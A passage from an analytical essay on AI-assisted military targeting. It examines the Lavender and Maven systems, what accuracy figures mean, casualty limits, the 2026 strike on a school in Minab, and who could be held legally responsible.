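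At 20 seconds per name, one officer would need about 206 hours to check all 37,000 names on the list. At an hour per name, 200 analysts working 12-hour days could finish in just over two weeks. The targeting directorate reportedly had hundreds of staff, though they had plenty of other work, and an hour might not be enough to establish who a person was. Still, an army that can strike thousands of targets a week can probably find more people to check them.

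One bigger problem with the 90% figure than the sample size is what counted as a correct answer. Abraham writes that the sample tested whether people belonged to Hamas, but elsewhere he describes the errors as people who were not in its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a clerk or policeman might belong to Hamas without being in its military wing. A source who had worked with the data scientists said they trained the system partly on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers, whom the source did not consider militants. If one in nine of the "correct" results were people like these, the real error rate would be 20%, or 7,400 people.

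The threshold also changed. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police and civil defence workers. A sample taken at one threshold does not establish the error rate at a lower one. The staff were also presumably checking Lavender against the army's own intelligence, some of which may have been used to produce the scores.

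The legal scholar Renato Wolf divides the use of such software into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and argues that armies must verify targets at every stage. For Lavender, this means checking whether the army's definition covers only people it may lawfully attack, whether a particular man fits that definition, and whether he is the person now carrying the phone or sleeping in the house. The sample tested only the second question, so it would not show whether a correctly classified man had lent his phone to his brother the next day.

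People often use "90% accurate" more loosely, to mean that a system is right about 90% of everyone it assesses. That would be a completely different claim. Take an invented population of one million adults, of whom 30,000 are militants and 970,000 are civilians:

| Invented system | Militants marked | Civilians marked | Share of marked people who are civilians | Right about everyone assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
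| Right about 90% of each group | 27,000 | 97,000 | 78% | 90% |
| Strict threshold | 27,000 | 3,000 | 10% | 99.4% |
| Lower threshold | 28,500 | 9,700 | 25% | 98.9% |
| Marks nobody | 0 | 0 | None | 97% |

The system that correctly classifies 90% of militants and 90% of civilians produces a list on which almost four in five people are civilians, because civilians far outnumber militants. To reduce that share to one in ten, it can wrongly flag only about three in every 1,000 civilians. Lowering the threshold from there adds only 1,500 militants to the list but more than triples the number of civilians, while overall accuracy barely changes. Anyone quoting an accuracy figure for such a system therefore needs to say what it is a percentage of.

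Feldstein told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that the strikes Israel carried out with the Gospel and Lavender had an error rate of about 10%. Abraham's figure concerns people on a list, before anyone had tried to find them, and does not cover strikes or the Gospel.

### Whether fewer errors would be enough

B. defended Lavender. Everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and *Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, quotes B. as having "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. This is a serious argument, because angry, exhausted people make bad decisions and software does not act out of revenge. But it compares Lavender with one grieving soldier, when the older procedure involved several officers and a lawyer. It also ignores that the people who chose the threshold and decided what would count as a Hamas operative had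 lived through the same week.

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The training data came largely from deserts, and Maven did worse in other surroundings. According to Manson, when the corps first used Maven in Ukraine, its models weren't adapted to snow or tanks, so the team had to gather new images and get engineers to retrain the models overnight.

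Those results are more than two years old, and the software has improved a good deal since then, so it may well now beat analysts at some of these tasks. Feldstein said he did not know Maven's error rate in Iran, and that it was either classified or had not been calculated. The 60% figure does not give a false-positive rate either, because overlooking a tank and mistaking a bus for a tank both count as errors, though only the second adds a bus to the target list.

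Shanahan thinks people often hold machines to an unfair standard. He said that in Maven's early days the team sometimes seemed to set a higher bar for machines than for people, even though books have been written about human mistakes and biases. His argument seems right in cases where a machine really does make fewer mistakes at the same task under the same conditions, because refusing to use it then means accepting avoidable deaths.

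A lower error rate can still produce more mistakes, because armies don't keep the number of targets the same. Suppose analysts produce 100 targets a week and get 16 wrong, while software produces 1,000 and gets 80 wrong. The software has half the error rate but makes five times as many mistakes. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the extra 900 targets were worth striking, which accuracy tests can't measure. Software can also repeat a single flaw, such as a bad definition in its training data, in every case it handles. Analysts' mistakes are more scattered, and colleagues have a better chance of noticing them.

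Shanahan wants the military to measure the error rates of people alone, machines alone, and the two working together. The combined rate matters most for systems like these, and it depends heavily on the reviewer. If software marks 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80 of the mistakes leaves 20, while one who accepts everything leaves all 100. An army could test its reviewers by slipping targets it knows are wrong into the queue and counting how many they approve.

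## Civilian harm and who answers for it

A reviewer who catches every wrong target can still approve strikes that kill many civilians, because an attack on a real militant may also kill the people around him. The laws of war address wrong targets and harm to bystanders separately. *Distinction* requires forces to attack only fighters and military objects, not civilians or civilian objects such as schools. *Proportionality* forbids an attack on a real military target if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers must also take all feasible precautions, including checking the target and choosing a time and weapon that spare civilians. Lawyers judge an attack by what the attackers knew or should have known beforehand, not by how it turned out.

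Human Rights Watch acknowledges, in discussing Where's Daddy?, that the laws of war allow an army to attack a commander at home. But a home usually has a family in it, so an army that waits for its targets to go home is choosing the place where proportionality is hardest to satisfy.

### Permitted civilian deaths

Abraham's sources said the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 to 20 civilians for each junior militant, and more than 100 for a senior commander. Sylvia explained in the RUSI paper that such a figure is a limit, and that a commander needs a superior's approval to exceed it for a valuable target.

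The Israeli army says it assesses each target individually, which amounts to denying that officers just applied a number. But an army could set a ceiling on civilian deaths and still require an individual assessment of each strike below it. American forces used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" in Iraq and Afghanistan, though Sylvia noted that Western armies tolerated far fewer deaths than Israel reportedly did.

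An officer can compare an estimate with a ceiling on civilian deaths in seconds, but proportionality also depends on the military value of the target. A man assembling rockets may matter far more to the war than one who guards a side street, even if both are junior. If officers treat everything under the ceiling as acceptable, a strike expected to kill 14 civilians could go ahead without anyone asking whether killing this particular man justifies those deaths. Given the number of strikes, Sylvia suspected that legal advisers had sometimes checked only whether the estimate was within the permitted figure.

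Suppose an army strikes 1,000 listed people, one in ten of whom is wrongly listed, and each strike kills 15 bystanders. It kills 15,100 civilians, counting the 100 it mistook for militants. With perfect identification, it would make only 900 strikes and kill 13,500 civilians. If it kept the 10% error rate but limited bystander deaths to five per strike, it would kill 5,100. In this example, the lower limit saves about six times as many people as perfect identification.

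Strikes often killed fewer people than the reported limit, which was the most that officers could approve. Fifteen deaths for each of Lavender's 37,000 names would be 555,000, about a quarter of Gaza's population. +972 Magazine reported that more than 34,000 Palestinians were killed in the first six and a half months of the war, a figure that includes fighters and people killed by any means.

It also depends on the estimate of who is in the building. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of an Israeli evacuation website that seemed to belong to a system for tracking the population and predicting civilian harm. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. The army reportedly tracked movement through mobile phones when many people had no electricity to charge them, so a flat could look empty while a family was inside.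 Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army used the data. The old census figures and uncharged phones are reasons to doubt the army's casualty estimates, although Sylvia saw no reason to, given the quality of its intelligence.

Commanders also chose the weapons. Officers told +972 that the army used unguided bombs on junior militants because it did not want to waste expensive ones on "garbage targets". Using guided bombs would not by itself have prevented civilian harm. RUSI points out that a guided 2,000-pound bomb can land exactly where its crew intends and still kill people hundreds of metres away.

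Even a lawful strike may be a bad idea. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser answer "could we?" and a policy adviser answer "should we?". A strike can split an alliance or turn a local community against the army, and no casualty ceiling accounts for those effects.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Kill Chain* (Baker, 2026) puts the death toll at 175 to 180, most of them girls between seven and twelve. Iran reported at least 168 dead, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary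 of a later Bloomberg investigation, gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, and says two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside it. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Air Force Times cites, shows that a wall separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

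President Trump publicly blamed Iran, but within two weeks a preliminary military inquiry had found that the United States carried out the strike, two American officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The Washington Post (2026) reported that the school was on an American target list, probably because of an intelligence error. The missiles therefore seem to have hit their assigned target.

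The Defense Intelligence Agency's database still listed the school as a military facility, and nobody had updated the entry since at least 2013. Maven processed the list that contained it. Much of the early argument was about whether Claude had chosen the school, which Baker considers a distraction. Baker thinks the important question is what happened to the kill chain as the military kept trying to shorten it, and that a chatbot has little to do with the answer.

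Findings that reporters have since obtained support Baker's point about the record. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news report on American coverage from September, says commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, also names the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

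The September findings also indicate that software played a larger part than Baker's argument implies. Investigators concluded that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven. Some had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on a target. They seem to have treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the record was sound, which is a less familiar form of automation bias. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it.

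Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes too far. The same article lists old intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts among the causes, and describes the Pentagon's civilian-protection office as gutted. The review has not been released, so all these details come from officials speaking to reporters.

Nobody has publicly established whether Maven proposed the school as a target or carried forward an existing entry. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon about this on 12 March. Claude's role is also unclear, though The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed people rather than AI.

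Baker's point about speed needs some qualification, because the school was a fixed building that had looked like a school for years, and planners had far more time to check it than they would have had for a moving launcher. If rechecking each of the first day's 1,000 targets against a recent image took half an hour, 50 analysts could have done it in ten hours, a workload the military could have managed. Outdated records can also lead to deaths when Maven isn't involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the databases meant to protect it failed to show that it had moved.

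### Competing explanations

The case against the tools is strongest for Lavender. Human Rights Watch argues that Lavender's method is unfit for finding lawful targets because it treats ordinary behaviour, such as changing phones, as grounds for suspicion. A high score also creates a presumption that someone is a target, although the law counts people as civilians unless there is good evidence otherwise. Where's Daddy?, which tracks targets through their phones, adds the risk that someone else has the phone.

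However, Human Rights Watch could not document when the army used the tools, or what other intelligence its officers used alongside them. A poor tool may do little harm if analysts treat its output as a lead and investigate properly. The checks are therefore at least as important as the algorithm, and the testimony about 20-second reviews is more damaging than anything known about the software's design.

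Sylvia's explanation is that Israel used AI for speed over accuracy. The RUSI paper cites the volume of strikes, the short reviews, and +972's report that the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants. Without those assessments, the army would not learn whom it had killed, and nobody could use the mistakes to correct the model. This is good evidence that the army cared more about output than error.

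But faster software need not mean less care. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official interviewed in Carnegie Council's *When the War Machine Decides* (2024), said commanders could use the time AI saves to pause and review targets more carefully, but she doubted that they would. If they don't, the reason lies in what their superiors reward, which is a matter of policy.

The lawyers and researchers whom +972 Magazine interviewed mostly blame human decisions. Commanders, not software, allowed attacks on more people in their homes and accepted more civilian deaths per strike. In the war's first days the army's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said the emphasis was "on what causes maximum damage".

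Sylvia's paper provides further evidence for this view. By mid-2024 civilians were dying at a slower rate than in the first months, which Sylvia attributed mainly to international pressure. The army presumably still had the same tools, so a change in what commanders were willing to do seems to have mattered a great deal. But the army had also used up many of its prepared targets by then, which may explain part of the decline.

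The reply is that a permissive policy still needed the names AI supplied. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist quoted by +972, allows for both points when he says the problem is "what the AI lets militaries do". Policy is the most convincing main cause of bystander deaths in Gaza, because the permitted number of such deaths applied even when the target was genuine.

It explains Minab much less well. Planners who believed the old entry would have expected few children, if any, so even a very strict casualty limit could have allowed the strike. The strike also wasn't part of the kind of crowded city fighting that worried Joshi. Protecting the school required an accurate record and someone to check it again.

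### Who could be held responsible

Several people can be responsible for one strike, and the analyst who approved the target is often the hardest to convict, because a prosecutor would have to prove more than a mistake. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, although the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in some cases of attacks on civilians. An analyst could know that about one name in ten was wrong without knowing that a particular name was. Approving hundreds of names with almost no check might still count as recklessness, but a court would have to accept that standard and see evidence of what the analyst knew.

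Commanders are more exposed to prosecution, because they set the score threshold, how many deaths are permitted and how much checking is done. For a disproportionate attack, the Court's statute requires proof that the commander knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. A written limit of 15 or 20 deaths would help show what the commander expected, though judges would still have to weigh the military value of each target. A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, if he or she had effective control over them and knew, or should have known, what they were doing.

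Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024), by the legal scholars Omar Yousef Shehabi and Asaf Lubin, warns that commanders bear responsibility for faulty targeting but have little ability to challenge an opaque system. The system's opacity is a poor excuse for a commander who chose to rely on it. Human Rights Watch argues that forces who act on such a system's recommendations without enough scrutiny, and harm civilians as a result, violate the laws of war and may commit war crimes.

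The case against a state is simpler because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do. A claimant has to show only that the forces broke a rule, not that any one person had criminal intent. An honest error made after every feasible check may not break a rule, but in Minab the 2018 images and the 2019 note suggest that a feasible check would have revealed the school. On the reported facts, the claim that the United States failed to take proper precautions is strong.

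Finding a court is harder. America's Federal Tort Claims Act, the usual route for suing the government over wrongful harm, excludes claims arising from wartime combat and claims for injuries suffered abroad. *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, reports that a lawsuit has been filed over the strike. A suit against the American government in its own courts would have to overcome both exclusions.

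The usual criminal theory against suppliers is aiding and abetting. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International told +972 Magazine that technology companies serving the Israeli army risk aiding and abetting crimes. A prosecutor would have to prove that the underlying crime occurred, that the company's staff contributed substantially to it, and that they had the required state of mind. Some courts have required that the helper knew the help would assist the crime, while the International Criminal Court's statute requires that the helper meant to assist it. This would be very hard to prove against the maker of a general product such as Google's photo search, which Israeli forces reportedly used to identify people in Gaza. A company that builds and maintains a targeting platform is much more directly connected to the strikes.

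Palantir has said of Minab that the data was not its job, and it could be right. The contract, the training manuals and the company's sales material would show who was supposed to catch stale records, and whether anyone at Palantir had led staff to expect Maven to catch them. Even if someone had, that would look more like negligence than complicity in a war crime, and American courts have sometimes shielded military contractors from negligence claims arising from combat.

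*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) describes how everyone involved can pass the blame along. The supplier can say it only provided a platform, the Pentagon can say it used the platform only for support, and the operator can say the data arrived already ranked. Hudson wants a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Commanders would object to stopping a whole campaign over one strike, but they could suspend strikes on one class of target, such as buildings whose records nobody has recently checked.

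### Secrecy and missing records

All of these cases depend on documents that armies keep to themselves. Shehabi and Lubin argue that outsiders can assess whether an intelligence process was reasonable only if there is a public record of it. For Minab, there is still very little public record. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that the officer conducting the independent review submitted a first version in April and that Central Command then held on to it. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July lawmakers publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). By late September the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility, although some Pentagon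 staff had known within hours that it was responsible.

Sometimes there may be no record of whether a strike used AI. Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths in war, followed up the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American air strike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior official had said that the strikes used AI targeting. The military accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. It now says it cannot tell whether any particular strike relied on machine learning.

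A year before that strike, the United States launched an international declaration on military AI that calls for systems people can audit. For targeting software, that would mean recording where each target came from, how old the intelligence was, what the software recommended, and who opened the file and for how long. Maven already handles most of those steps on one platform, so keeping such a log should be easier than before.
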